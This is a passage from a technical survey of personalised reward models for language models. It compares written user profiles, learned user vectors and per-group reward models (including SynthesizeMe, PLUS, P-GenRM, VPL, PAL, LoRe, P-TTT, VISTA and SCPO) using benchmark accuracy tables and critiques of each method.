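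The trained decoder also performed better than a prompted one, and its stated probabilities matched actual frequencies more closely. A possible reason, given by Sorensen (2025) in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, is that the usual training that turns a language model into an instruction-following assistant makes it worse at adapting to subjective judgements. If so, a better general assistant will not necessarily be better at using a profile.

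The evidence is weakest for chat preferences, the task closest to reward modelling. On PRISM, the decoder's accuracy rose from 56.6% with no information about the participant to 60.4% with a profile, but it reached 60.1% with only the participant's study location. The dataset had about 8,000 ratings, and the margins of error are up to 2 points. The claim that profiles keep over 70% of the information therefore rests on opinion surveys and content moderation, and may not hold for choices between chatbot answers.

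### Prompting and training on the same users

Ryan and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of prompting and training, because they tested both on the same people. Their SynthesizeMe method starts from a user's past choices, typically 5 to 15 of them. For each pair of answers, a language model predicts which one the user preferred and gives a reason, and the method discards the reason if the prediction is wrong. The method does this ten times on random subsets of the user's choices and keeps the set of reasons that best predicts the same user's other choices. The language model then writes a persona from those reasons. Finally, the method selects the past choices that work best as examples alongside the persona.

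Their benchmark, PersonalRewardBench (a different project from Personalized RewardBench), has 131 users from Chatbot Arena and 723 from PRISM. It splits the users into training, validation and test sets, with 23, 19 and 89 users from Arena and 280, 65 and 378 from PRISM. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent for Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

| Method | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
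| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted judge, no user information | 53.7 | 56.7 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
| Prompted judge, persona only | 57.4 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| Prompted judge, best SynthesizeMe prompt | 61.6 | 62.0 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| Fine-tuned shared model | 68.3 | 71.5 | 64.3 | 63.5 |
| Fine-tuned with personas | 67.3 | 72.2 | 63.1 | 64.0 |
| Fine-tuned with personas and examples | 69.7 | 72.2 | 62.7 | 63.4 |

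Fine-tuning beats the best prompt by 6 to 10 points, but the shared model achieves that whole gain without a profile. Adding personas to the training data helps in three of six settings, counting a smaller Llama that is not in the table, and always by less than the margin of error (about 5 points on Arena and 2 on PRISM). Ryan and colleagues therefore recommend SynthesizeMe mainly for prompting.

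This result is disappointing for the recipe, but it isn't a very good test of it. Only 4,169 of the 23,025 Arena training pairs and 25,878 of the 43,532 PRISM pairs came with a SynthesizeMe prompt, because the other users had left too little data. Users also wrote their own prompts, so pairs with reversed labels must have been rare, and ignoring the personas it did get would have raised the model's loss only slightly. The test users were also not strictly unseen, because the training set excluded only the pairs used to score them and could have included their other choices.

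### Training the profile writer as well

SynthesizeMe and Sorensen's encoder write profiles without feedback from the model that will use them. *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PLUS, which trains the summariser and the reward model together, alternating between them. The summariser, which has 3 billion parameters, reads a few of a user's past choices and writes a summary z of at most 100 words. The reward model then scores two answers to a new prompt with z in its input, and the summariser's reward is the conditioned loss with its sign reversed. This reward is −0.69 when a vague summary leaves the two scores equal and −0.13 when a summary puts the chosen answer 2 points ahead, so reinforcement learning favours summaries that help predict choices.

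On a dataset of simulated cat lovers and dog lovers, the untrained summariser sometimes wrote that a user liked short, factual information, which was true of the text but didn't help predict the user's next choice. After training, it wrote that the user wanted to hear about cats.

PLUS made large gains on simulated users. On UF-P-2, where users care about either helpfulness or honesty, a shared model scored 58.1%, a reward model with untrained summaries 59.9% and PLUS 69.4%. (The shared model would have scored 50% if the two groups' preferences in the test set had been exact opposites.) PLUS matched the oracle score of 69.1%, which was obtained by stating the user's true preference in the input. On UF-P-4, PLUS scored 62.1% and the oracle 70.6%.

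Nam and colleagues also tried training only the reward model or only the summariser. With GPT-4o writing the summaries and a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on them, accuracy on UF-P-2 was only 59.3%. With a trained summariser and a fixed reward model, accuracy ranged from 42% to 54% across the two datasets. Supporters of training would predict the second result, since a good profile did not help a reward model that had not learned to use it. However, these models were very small and might have done badly with any prompt.

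PLUS performs much worse on real people. Nam and colleagues trained it on data from 1,000 PRISM participants, then tested it on new conversations with the same people and on 308 people held out of training.

| Reward model | Known users | Unseen users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared | 59.8 | 62.9 |
| Shared, also estimating the spread of opinion | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Past choices in the input | 60.1 | 60.6 |
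| Summaries from an untrained summariser | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| PLUS | 62.9 | 59.7 |
| Users' own survey ratings in the input | 62.6 | 62.3 |

PLUS has the highest accuracy on known users but nearly the lowest on unseen ones, where neither summaries nor the users' own ratings beat an ordinary shared model. Nam and colleagues attribute the weak results on unseen users to a dataset that is small relative to the diversity of its users. The lead on known users is uncertain, because a test of about 1,000 pairs has a margin of error of roughly 3 points.

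A further reason may be that two models trained together can settle on phrases that work for the training users but have little to do with what the words mean. Sorensen and colleagues kept their encoder fixed partly to avoid this. The untrained summariser did better than the trained one on unseen users, by 62.3% to 59.7%, which fits this explanation. However, PLUS transferred well in a simulated test, which counts against it. After training on users who preferred cats or dogs, PLUS scored 93.7% on users who preferred rabbits or birds, compared with 72.5% for a model with the past choices in its input.

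The summaries can also be given to a model that was never trained on them. With PLUS summaries, GPT-4o's accuracy on new PRISM users rose from 65.9% to 72.1%, while GPT-4.1's stayed at 74.35%. Either GPT-4.1, the more accurate model, needed a profile less, or the summaries held little that was specific to the user. Nam and colleagues also report that GPT-4o's answers with the summary beat its default answers in 72% of comparisons. But the reward model in the last row of the table judged those comparisons, and it correctly predicts the choices of unseen users only 62.3% of the time.

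### Writing out the reasons for a score

The best results on PersonalRewardBench come from a reward model that writes its own profile of the user each time it scores. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Community Alignment, present it in *P-GenRM*. The model reads three of the user's past choices and the new prompt, describes the user, sets weighted criteria for that prompt, and scores each answer against them. The same user can therefore get different criteria for a question about music and one about moral responsibility.

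Training has three stages. OpenAI's o3 first wrote model analyses, with access to the users' stated preferences as well as their choices, and P-GenRM learned to imitate the ones that passed a filter. Reinforcement learning followed, with the reward

R = 0.5 × (process score) + 1.0 × (outcome score)

The outcome score is 1 if the chosen answer gets the higher mark and 0 otherwise. The process score is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the analysis covers the user's explicit preferences, which P-GenRM has to infer from past choices. A process score of 0.8 adds 0.4 to the reward, for a total of 1.4 if the ranking is correct and 0.4 if it is wrong. The last stage drops the process score and adds a growing share of difficult pairs.

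Zhang and colleagues measured what each part contributes by removing it from the 8-billion-parameter version. The shared model is there for comparison.

| Training | Arena | PRISM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56.4 | 52.0 |
| Imitation | 66.8 | 57.1 |
| Imitation, then RL on the process score only | 69.1 | 60.9 |
| Imitation, then RL on the outcome score only | 70.2 | 62.7 |
| Imitation, then RL on both | 71.1 | 63.8 |
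| All three stages | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| Fine-tuned shared model | 67.2 | 63.3 |

Averaged over both datasets and two model sizes, P-GenRM beats the best earlier method by about 2.3 points. It also does better with users whose preferences are unusual. When Zhang and colleagues grouped PRISM users by inferred preference and gave every group equal weight, P-GenRM still scored 65.2%, while a 70-billion-parameter shared model dropped from 63.4% to 60.6%.

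Some of this may not come from the profile. P-GenRM writes out its reasoning before it scores, which it learned to do from o3, while the shared model returns only a number. The ablations do not include a version that reasons without information about the user. The user's past choices in the input do matter, however. Versions built for one, two, three and four past choices scored 59.8%, 64.6%, 72.7% and 72.5% on Arena, so the method did worse than the shared model when it had only one choice.

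Extra computation when the model is in use adds a further 3 points. P-GenRM scores each answer 16 times, with a fresh analysis of the user each time, and 8 more times using the past choices of similar users instead of the user's own. It finds similar users by assigning the user to one of 50 prototypes, which summarise clusters of inferred preferences, and taking the nearest users assigned to the same prototype. Adding the two averages raises accuracy to 75.9% on Arena and 68.1% on PRISM. Most of the gain comes from repetition, because 32 scorings from the user's own choices reach 75.6% and 67.7%. Using similar users mainly saves computation, and using too many reduces accuracy. With 16 scorings of each kind, accuracy falls to 72.6% and 64.6%, slightly below a single scoring.

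Zhang and colleagues present a test on LaMP-QA, a set of questions from the Stack Exchange forums, as evidence that P-GenRM generalises to new users. Six language models answered the questions, and three graded the answers against what each asker had said they needed. Two of the graders, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the six, so they marked their own answers. Zhang and colleagues then compared each reward model's ranking of the six with the graders' ranking. P-GenRM's average correlation was 0.638, compared with 0.619 for the much larger Qwen3-235B and 0.524 for Llama-3.1-8B, the model it is built on. Spearman's correlation between two rankings of six items changes in steps of at least 0.057, so P-GenRM's lead over Qwen, averaged over three subject areas, amounts to one step in one area. The test also adds up scores over many askers, which averages out most of their differences.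 A reward model could therefore do well by recognising which language model writes better answers in general.

They also used P-GenRM to train a policy. Three language models rated how well the answers suited each user, on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 2.95 to 3.35 with reinforcement learning, and to 3.32 with direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on pairs that P-GenRM has labelled. Both scores are higher than those of untrained models nine times the size (3.16 and 3.21), and the intervals over five runs do not overlap. They report no policy trained with a shared reward model, so it is unclear how much of the 0.4-point gain comes from personalisation and how much from better answers overall.

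### What gets lost in a profile

Critics object that a paragraph cannot hold everything a person's choices reveal. Sorensen and colleagues' own figures show a loss of about a quarter, and in SynthesizeMe the personas were often the weaker part of the prompt. On Arena, the 70-billion-parameter judge scored 62.0% with a persona and examples of the user's choices, but 53.7% with the persona alone, which was worse than with neither.

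However, losing detail can help when the topic changes. In the simulated tests of PLUS, summaries did better than the full record of past choices, apparently because a model given the full record was influenced too much by the topics of those choices. Whether to compress therefore depends on how similar new questions are to past ones, and a developer can supply both the summary and the full record if the input has room.

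A more serious problem for anyone interested in values is that inferred profiles mostly describe other things. When Ryan and colleagues clustered the Arena personas, the largest groups were analytical depth (93 personas) and structured information (82), while social and environmental concerns accounted for 8. For PLUS on PRISM, the summariser is instructed that preferences tend to vary in things like verbosity and fluency, and not to focus on topics. In one of P-GenRM's analyses, of a question about moral responsibility, alignment with the user's values and tone got 5 points out of 100. Real gains in accuracy from such profiles could therefore be weak evidence that a reward model can match a person's values.

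Inferred values may also be wrong. Different values can explain the same few choices, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that the encoder may pick one arbitrarily. Personas from the 70-billion-parameter Llama matched what the same PRISM user had said they wanted from a language model in 56% of cases, compared with about 47% for a random user's statement. None of these experiments tested whether users would correct such mistakes.

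### Stated values and actual choices

Asking people directly avoids the guesswork, but their answers may not predict their choices. In the PRISM results above, a reward model that used people's own ratings of what mattered to them scored 62.3% on unseen users, slightly below the shared model's 62.9%. When Zhang and colleagues gave o3 information about PRISM participants, a self-description raised its accuracy from 62.4% to 63.2%, about as much as basic demographics did. Explicit instructions on how the AI should behave raised it to 64.2%, and a persona that o3 inferred from past choices raised it to 64.0%. Combining the instructions, the persona and the users' ratings raised it to 66.2%, so stated and inferred preferences seem to contain partly different information.

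A supporter of the recipe can reply that it does not depend on stated values predicting a user's choices. A developer who wants answers that fit a user's considered values can label the preference pairs from the written profile, as in EVALUESTEER, and measure value-profile accuracy. The disagreement is then about what the reward model is for, and more data on choices would not settle it.

The experiments on stated preferences are also a poor test of values as psychologists measure them. PRISM's ratings cover eight qualities of a chatbot, including fluency, factuality, safety and one called "values". Most are qualities that hardly anyone opposes. Nam and colleagues print three participants' ratings, and all three gave factuality 100 out of 100. None of the four projects trained a reward model on profiles from an instrument like the Portrait Values Questionnaire, whose scoring forces some values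 to rank below others.

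## The case for learning each user's reward from their choices

Many preferences are hard to put into words, so a written profile can miss them. A reader may immediately dislike a condescending answer but be unable to say which phrases made it condescending. Instead of asking for a description, supporters of learning from choices have the user pick between answers a few times, work out which reward best explains the picks, and store it as numbers. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argue that preferences are subjective and difficult to articulate, so users would struggle to say how much weight each quality of an answer should get.

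The most direct way to learn each user's reward would be to train a separate reward model for every user, but this typically takes thousands of choices per person, according to *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. The methods below therefore divide the reward model into a large shared part, fitted to everyone's choices, and a small personal part, computed from one user's choices. Recommender systems have long worked this way, using many people's ratings to predict the ratings a particular user has not given.

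### VPL: a vector computed from the choices

Variational Preference Learning (VPL), by Poddar and colleagues, adds a second network, the encoder. It reads a few pairs that one user has labelled and returns a Gaussian distribution over vectors, which represents the system's best guess about the user and how uncertain it is. Training draws a vector z from this distribution and lowers

−log σ(r(x, y⁺, z) − r(x, y⁻, z)) + KL(q(z | choices) ‖ p(z))

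The first term is the earlier conditioned loss, with the vector in place of a text profile. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the user's distribution q is from a prior p shared by all users. It discourages the encoder from isolating training users from each other in the vector space, so that vectors between them also produce sensible scores for new users.

For an unseen user, VPL's encoder takes the new choices and outputs the distribution in one pass, without any fitting. Poddar and colleagues compare this to a chatbot that asks each new user 2 to 8 questions from a fixed survey. The width of the distribution can also guide which questions to ask. In simulated robot tasks, choosing the most informative questions gave the same performance with half as many.

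VPL can keep reward scales from differing widely between users by replacing an answer's raw score with its average probability of being preferred to other answers, which lies between 0 and 1 for every user.

With GPT-2 as the language model, VPL scored 74.8% on UF-P-2, compared with 49.8% for a shared reward model, and 61.5% on UF-P-4, compared with 53.5%. But when Wang and colleagues reran the original code on two newer small models, it scored 50.2% on UF-P-2 with both, no better than guessing.

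A likely reason is posterior collapse, in which the encoder returns the prior for every user. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) also observed this in simulated control tasks in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*. Collapse makes the second term of the loss zero, but it leaves z as pure noise, so the model is effectively a single one shared by all users. Avoiding collapse would lower the loss substantially on UF-P-2, since its two users disagree on every pair. Early in training, however, z does not yet predict anything, so returning the prior is the easiest way to lower the loss.

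### PAL: a point among prototypes

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, start from the ideal point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. Each user has an ideal answer somewhere in a space and prefers whichever of two answers lies closer to it. PAL builds the ideal point a_u as a weighted average of K prototypes, which all users share:

a_u = w₁p₁ + … + w_K p_K, where the weights are at least 0 and sum to 1

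r_u(x, y) = −‖f(x, y) − f(a_u)‖²

Here f is a trained network that maps answers into a space where distance reflects how similar people find them. (The minus sign makes closer answers score higher.)

Suppose that only length matters, measured in hundreds of words, and that the prototypes are at 1 and 5. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 put a user's ideal at 2, or 200 words. Answers of 250 and 350 words have squared distances of 0.25 and 2.25 from that ideal, so the shorter one leads by 2 and the user picks it with 88% probability. The 250-word answer leads a 50-word answer by the same margin. PAL can therefore represent a preference for a moderate amount of something, which a score that only rises or only falls with length cannot.

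In this example, a user who wants 600 words falls outside the range from 1 to 5, so no weighted average of the prototypes can match that preference. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not generalise to users outside the region the prototypes span.

A second version, PAL-B, lets the ideal depend on the prompt and replaces distance with a product:

r_u(x, y) = f(y) · (w₁g₁(x) + … + w_K g_K(x))

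Each g_k is a prototype that changes with the prompt, so the same weights can favour a short answer about a recipe and a long one about a diagnosis.

For an unseen user, PAL fits only the K weights. Chen and colleagues prove for a simplified, linear version that the number of choices needed per user grows with K, not with D, the number of coordinates in the embedding. This holds once there are on the order of D² training users. LoRe uses embeddings of 4,096 numbers, which would make D² about 17 million. The theorem therefore explains why sharing helps but guarantees little for a dataset the size of PRISM.

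On summaries of Reddit posts, PAL reached 91.6% accuracy on unseen users with 10 choices from each, and 20 choices were enough to match its accuracy on known users. An earlier personalised method that treats all new users alike scored 55.3%. But the labels in this dataset follow a rule that a majority always prefers the longer summary and a minority the shorter one, so PAL only had to learn which length each person preferred. Chen and colleagues say that real datasets may not be diverse enough for a better test, because annotators often follow strict rubrics. On real choices between generated images, PAL beat the best existing model even with only one prototype, and therefore no personalisation.

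### LoRe and PReF: shared basis rewards and personal weights

Low-rank models have the simplest formula:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V · w_u

The embedding e(x, y) is a list of D numbers that a language model computes for the prompt and answer. The shared matrix V turns the embedding into a few basis rewards, and the user's weights w_u determine how much each one counts. Bose and colleagues point out that PAL-B is a special case of this approach.

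Suppose answer A scores 1.0 higher than answer B on the first basis reward and 0.8 lower on the second. For a user with weights (0.9, 0.1), the gap is 0.9 × 1.0 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.82, which gives a 69% chance of preferring A. For a user with weights (0.2, 0.8), the gap is 0.2 × 1.0 − 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.44, and the chance falls to 39%.

The same numbers determine how many choices it takes to tell these two users apart. Each time a new user picks A on a pair like this, the odds in favour of the first set of weights rise by a factor of 0.69/0.39, or 1.77, and each time the user picks B, they halve. A user with the first set of weights picks A about seven times in ten, so ten such pairs typically move the odds from even to about 7 to 1, and twenty pairs to nearly 50 to 1. Pairs on which the two users differ more sharply would distinguish them in fewer choices, while a pair on which both basis rewards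 have the same gap would not help.

LoRe takes its embeddings from a frozen reward model and learns V together with the training users' weights. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and LoRe uses validation data to choose the number of basis rewards, between 2 and 50. With 5 basis rewards and 1,000 training users, LoRe learns 25,480 parameters, compared with about 2.4 million for VPL on the same embeddings. Restricting the weights makes them easier to fit, but it also means that LoRe can't represent some users' preferences. In the example above, the predicted chance that a user prefers A must lie between 31% and 73%. If every basis reward favours A, LoRe must predict that every user favours it too.

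PReF, the method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, allows weights of any size or sign. This makes training less stable, because V and the weights are multiplied together and many combinations of the two fit equally well. PReF therefore starts with a table with one row per training user and one column per pair, and uses singular value decomposition to split it into two thin matrices. These give a rough first estimate of the weights and the basis rewards, which ordinary training then improves. The method needs training data in which several people have judged the same pairs.

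For a new user, PReF keeps the basis rewards fixed and fits the weights by logistic regression, which has a single best solution. After each choice the user makes, it finds the direction in which the weights are most uncertain and generates two responses that differ in that direction for the user to compare. If the first few pairs differed mainly on one basis reward, the next will differ on another. On simulated users, five choices were enough to beat a shared reward model, and 10 to 20 were enough to determine the weights.

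| Method | Computed for an unseen user | Choices per unseen user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VPL | A vector, in one pass through the encoder | 2–8 |
| PAL | K weights on the prototypes | 10–20 |
| LoRe | 2–50 weights on the basis rewards | 9 (simulated users), about 4 (PRISM), 50 (summaries) |
| PReF | Weights on the basis rewards | 10–20, chosen one at a time |

All four methods need training data that shows which choices came from the same person. Kalra and colleagues offer a method that works without this information. For every pair in the dataset, they subtract the embedding of the rejected option from that of the chosen one, then use principal component analysis to find the main directions in which these differences vary. Each direction, and its opposite, becomes a basis reward. For a new user, the method gives most weight to the directions that best explain that user's choices. They have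 tested this on simulated driving and robot control, where the options are sequences of actions, but not yet on language models.

### P-TTT: writing the choices into the model's weights

Fitting each user's weights from scratch misses the chance to learn during training how to fit them well. Meta reward modelling (MRM), which Hongru Cai and colleagues proposed in 2026, also combines shared reward functions. But it learns a common starting point from which a little fine-tuning on a new user's choices leads to good predictions. Among the earlier methods that Wang and colleagues tested, MRM did best in most tests.

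When the researchers reversed the labels, models with past choices in their input rarely changed a prediction. Their method, P-TTT (Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training, September 2026), addresses this failure by taking the past choices out of the input and using them to change some of the model's weights.

The change affects one matrix W in every sixth layer or so. As the model finishes reading an answer, it holds a long vector k at that layer, which summarises the prompt and the answer, and W turns k into the layer's output. Let v be the direction in which the output has to move to raise the final score, which P-TTT derives from the weights of the reward model's last layer. For a past choice with vectors k⁺ (chosen) and k⁻ (rejected), P-TTT wants W to send k⁺ towards v and k⁻ away from it, so it uses the loss

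L(W) = v·Wk⁻ − v·Wk⁺

This loss is linear in W, so its gradient does not depend on W and the update needs no repeated optimisation:

W_new = W + η v(k⁺)ᵀ − η v(k⁻)ᵀ

where η is a step size. A new answer with vector k then gets an output that has moved by η v (k⁺ − k⁻)·k. If k resembles the answer the user chose, the score goes up, and if it resembles the rejected one, the score goes down. The effects of several past choices add up.

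Within a single layer, this is the same as taking one gradient step on a personal linear model that starts from zero and takes k as input. One step is normally a crude fit, but the developers train the rest of the network with these updates in place, so it learns vectors k for which one step works. P-TTT resembles MRM in that respect.

Reversing every label in the history reverses the sign of k⁺ − k⁻ for each pair, and Wang and colleagues prove that the personal adjustment to the gap between two new answers then changes sign exactly. The prediction flips only if this adjustment is larger than the gap given by the shared part of the model. If the shared part favours answer A by 0.3 and the user's history moves the gap by −0.5, the gap is −0.2 before the reversal and 0.8 after it, so the prediction changes from B to A. If the shared part favours A by 0.7, the gap is 0.2 before the reversal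 and 1.2 after it, so the model predicts A both times. In the label-reversal test, 78% of P-TTT's correct predictions changed, compared with 14% for models that had the history in their input.

Accuracy rose as well. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-0.5B, with four past choices per user.

| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared model | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
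| History in the input | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
| VPL | 50.2 | 57.7 | 50.1 |
| MRM | 69.6 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
| P-TTT | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 |

Results with Llama-3.2-1B were similar, with P-TTT scoring 74.5%, 64.6% and 62.5%. When Wang and colleagues replaced the preference loss with one that trains the matrix to predict the next words, accuracy on UF-P-2 fell to 50.1%. The gain therefore depends on training with the user's choices, not just the text of the history. P-TTT was 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as reading the history in the input and 6 to 10 times as fast as fine-tuning for each user.

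All of these users are simulated, and only PersonalLLM includes unseen ones. Unseen users make up 20 of its 120 test users, but Wang and colleagues report a single accuracy for all 120. They also draw the histories from one pool of 100 pairs per dataset, which is more like giving new users a fixed questionnaire than learning from whatever they happen to ask a chatbot.

The competing methods also did unusually badly. PLUS scored 69.4% on UF-P-2 in the tests by Nam and colleagues but 51.8% here, so part of P-TTT's lead may reflect how poorly other methods work with models this small. Simulated users never make mistakes, so reacting strongly to every label is always right. Doing so could be a weakness with real people, who sometimes click carelessly or change their minds.

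### VISTA: values inferred from survey answers

The methods so far learn from choices between model responses, which reflect both values and tastes in style. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) keeps the numerical profile but computes it from answers to questions about values. It uses data from 5,652 British and American respondents to the World Values Survey and turns each survey answer into a choice between first-person statements, such as "religion is important in my life" and its opposite.

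VISTA's encoder, a version of VPL's, takes the statements a person chose and returns a distribution over 32-dimensional vectors. A second network, the decoder, scores any statement for a person with a given vector. For questions with two options, the decoder uses the Bradley–Terry rule, so it is in effect a small personalised reward model for statements.

To prevent posterior collapse, Xu and colleagues borrowed a technique called swap-guided regularisation. It creates a mirror image of each user, with every two-option answer reversed, and trains the encoder to give the two opposite vectors. An encoder that ignores the answers cannot do this. (The technique does not always rescue VPL. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, a reward model built on it reached only 52.7% and 50.6% on UF-P-2.)

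The evaluation compares results using each person's own vector, the average person's vector and the vector of a randomly assigned other person. PrimeX is a separate survey of 858 Americans. The model predicted their opinions on medicine, science and risk from 18 answers about general beliefs, such as whether the world is safe. Contested questions are those on which people were more evenly split. The figures show percentage accuracy on questions whose answers the encoder had not seen.

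| Questions | Own vector | Average person | Another person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World Values Survey, all | 78.9 | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| World Values Survey, contested | 71.1 | 58.7 | 55.1 |
| PrimeX, all | 63.2 | 61.5 | 61.2 |
| PrimeX, contested | 60.0 | 57.5 | 57.2 |

On the World Values Survey, knowing the person adds 6 points over knowing the population, and twice that on contested questions. This is some of the better evidence that a short list of numbers can capture an individual's values. On PrimeX, knowing the person adds less than 2 points. PAL and LoRe did no better there, so the weakness is not specific to VISTA. The difference between the surveys probably comes from how closely the known answers relate to the ones the model has to predict. A World Values Survey respondent has given about 130 answers, several of them on the same topic as the question to predict, whereas on PrimeX,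 a person's belief that the world is safe is little help in predicting whether they think modern medicine is worth its cost.

VISTA can also choose its questions. It estimates how much each remaining question would reveal about the answers it needs to predict, and stops when the highest estimate falls below a set fraction of the estimate for the first question. On the World Values Survey, it stopped after an average of 8.1 of 131 questions and had achieved 94% of the gain from a full history. A standard adaptive test, which places each person on a single scale, achieved at most 42%. However, the two methods differed in accuracy by only 1.65 points, which implies a full gain of about 3 points.

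That gain is small because in this experiment the vector steered a separate language model, Llama-3-8B, which made the predictions. With a full history, the steered Llama correctly predicted 64.9% of the World Values Survey answers, far fewer than VISTA's own decoder. Llama predicted 62.3% when all of a person's answers were put in its prompt instead. On contested questions the two methods scored 55.5% and 55.2%, and on PrimeX they were within half a point of each other. So with real people, storing the profile as numbers did little better than writing it out, although the numbers take up no room in the prompt. The steering network had also trained on thousands of survey answers, while the prompted model had only had its probabilities recalibrated.

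Xu and colleagues note that survey answers are not behaviour, and that general values only modestly predict what people do. They have not tested whether a vector inferred from survey answers predicts which chatbot responses people choose, as a reward model would need it to.

### Overfitting to a handful of choices

A few choices fit many different sets of weights, and most of those sets predict the next choice badly. Take a new user who has answered only the example pair, with gaps of 1.0 and −0.8, and picked A. Without any restriction, the weights that best explain this choice are infinitely large, and the model becomes certain that the user would always choose the same way. PReF prevents this by adding a penalty to the loss:

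−log σ(w·d) + (β/2)‖w‖²

where d is the pair's list of gaps. With β = 1, the best weights are about (0.36, −0.29), which give a 64% chance that the user would pick A again.

The penalty makes the model less confident, but the direction of the weights still depends only on the user's few answers, not on what most people prefer. This may explain a result in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), which tested PReF on PersonalLLM's simulated users. When the users' tastes differed most, PReF's accuracy was 94.4% for users in its training data and 81.1% for unseen users. A shared reward model scored 90.5% on the unseen users, so personalisation reduced accuracy for them. The paper's own method, which also tracks the uncertainty of its estimates, scored 95.1%.

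The problem also appears with real people. When Bose and colleagues tested the methods on PRISM with about four choices per user, VPL fell from 64.6% on known users to 58.2% on unseen ones, and PAL fell from 70.8% to 59.0%. Both scores on unseen users were below the shared model's 61.0%. LoRe scored 71.0% on both groups, though it was less accurate than a shared model in a later rerun on simulated users. More choices did not necessarily help, since the vectors that VPL and PAL computed for new users hardly changed as choices were added.

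A better remedy is to base each new user's initial estimate on what earlier users preferred and move away from it only as evidence about the new user builds up. VISTA starts from the encoder's estimate μ₀, which reflects the whole population, and refines it with 100 gradient steps on the user's own answers. A penalty of (λ/2)‖μ − μ₀‖² keeps the estimate close to μ₀ when the user has given few answers.

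Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, apply the same principle to a tutoring chatbot that begins with no data. For each question, it shows answers in two of six teaching styles, and the student picks one. After every session of 24 questions, the system updates its estimate of how students' preferences vary and uses it as the starting point for the next student. This method removed 44–48% of the avoidable loss in answer quality compared with showing random pairs of styles. But a language model simulated the students, and the system selects among fixed prompts rather than training a reward model.

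### Profiles that no one can read

Users cannot correct a list of weights the way they can correct a text profile. If their views change, they have to make new choices until these outweigh the old ones.

Even the developer cannot learn much from a single weight. In a low-rank model, different basis rewards with different weights can give the same predictions. If the developer replaces the two basis rewards in the earlier example with their sum and their difference, the gaps of the pair change from 1.0 and −0.8 to 0.2 and 1.8, and the first user's weights change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.4). The total is still 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.82, and the totals for all other pairs also stay the same. A weight of 0.9 therefore has meaning only relative to a particular set of basis rewards, and if the developer retrains them, the stored weights of existing users may become useless. LoRe's rule that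 weights are non-negative and sum to 1 excludes many of these alternatives, but not all.

This is a particular problem for matching value profiles. Readers can see whether a written persona describes values or style, but they cannot tell from a vector's accuracy which of the two it has captured.

Supporters can reply that researchers can still interpret such vectors by comparing them with what people say about themselves. Xu and colleagues examined how VISTA's steering differs between people and found that the main axis on the World Values Survey runs from religious traditionalism to its opposite. Where the steered model placed unseen respondents on this axis correlated at 0.73 with where their own answers placed them. This worked with a profile built from questions about values, and nobody has shown the same for VPL's vectors or LoRe's weights. The result also means that storing a profile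 as numbers does not make it private, because anyone with the model can estimate how religious a person is from a vector that the person cannot read.

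## The case for training one reward model per group

One person rarely makes enough choices to train a reward model. The PRISM participants who talked to the models rated about 49 answers each. At that rate, the 63 participants born in Chile would together have rated about 3,000. Supporters of group models therefore train one reward model on the pooled choices of a country or community. A new Chilean user then has a working reward model from the first message, without a survey or test questions. A developer can also inspect twenty group models one by one, which would be impractical with a million personal models.

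The other argument is about fairness. Kirk and colleagues treat taking part in alignment as a matter of justice, and one of their experiments shows what can happen when only some people do. They repeatedly drew 100 participants from PRISM's US sample, found the language model those 100 liked best, and worked out how well it would suit everyone else. When all 100 were white, their choice suited the US sample as a whole at least as well as the choice of a representative 100, but it left non-white participants worse off. No single model suited most people, and even the most popular had only a 45% chance of coming first when a participant saw it alongside three others. If a community has its own reward model, its preferences count even when it is too small to shift the average.

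### Few-shot prediction with Group Preference Optimization

*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) was an early attempt to serve many groups. Its method, GPO, pairs a language model with a small transformer. The language model turns each survey question and answer option into an embedding. The transformer reads a list of these embeddings, some labelled with the share of the group that chose the option, and predicts the missing shares. It is trained on many groups, so it learns which opinions tend to go together. For a new group, the developer supplies 15 or 20 examples of the group's opinions and changes no weights.

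GPO matched survey answers 7.1% better than the next-best method for 22 US demographic groups and 8.4% better for 14 countries. Zhao, Dang and Grover also trained a separate reward model for each group on the same 15 or 20 examples, but these did worse than language models fine-tuned on those examples, probably because they overfitted. Training one reward model per group is therefore a poor idea unless the developer has thousands of choices from the group. GPO was designed for multiple-choice opinions, and the researchers left longer answers to future work.

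### How SCPO trains a model for one country

Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization (SCPO) does train one reward model per group, and it uses people's ratings of chatbot answers. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, start from a general reward model r_g, which its developers trained on broad preference data. For every preference pair from the group, they compute the probability that the general model gives to the choice the group member made:

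p = σ(r_g(x, y⁺) − r_g(x, y⁻))

SCPO discards the pair if p is at or above a threshold τ. With τ = 0.5, this leaves only the pairs on which the general model disagrees with the group member, about 41% of the data. The idea is that the general model has already learned the rest. Each remaining pair then gets a weight:

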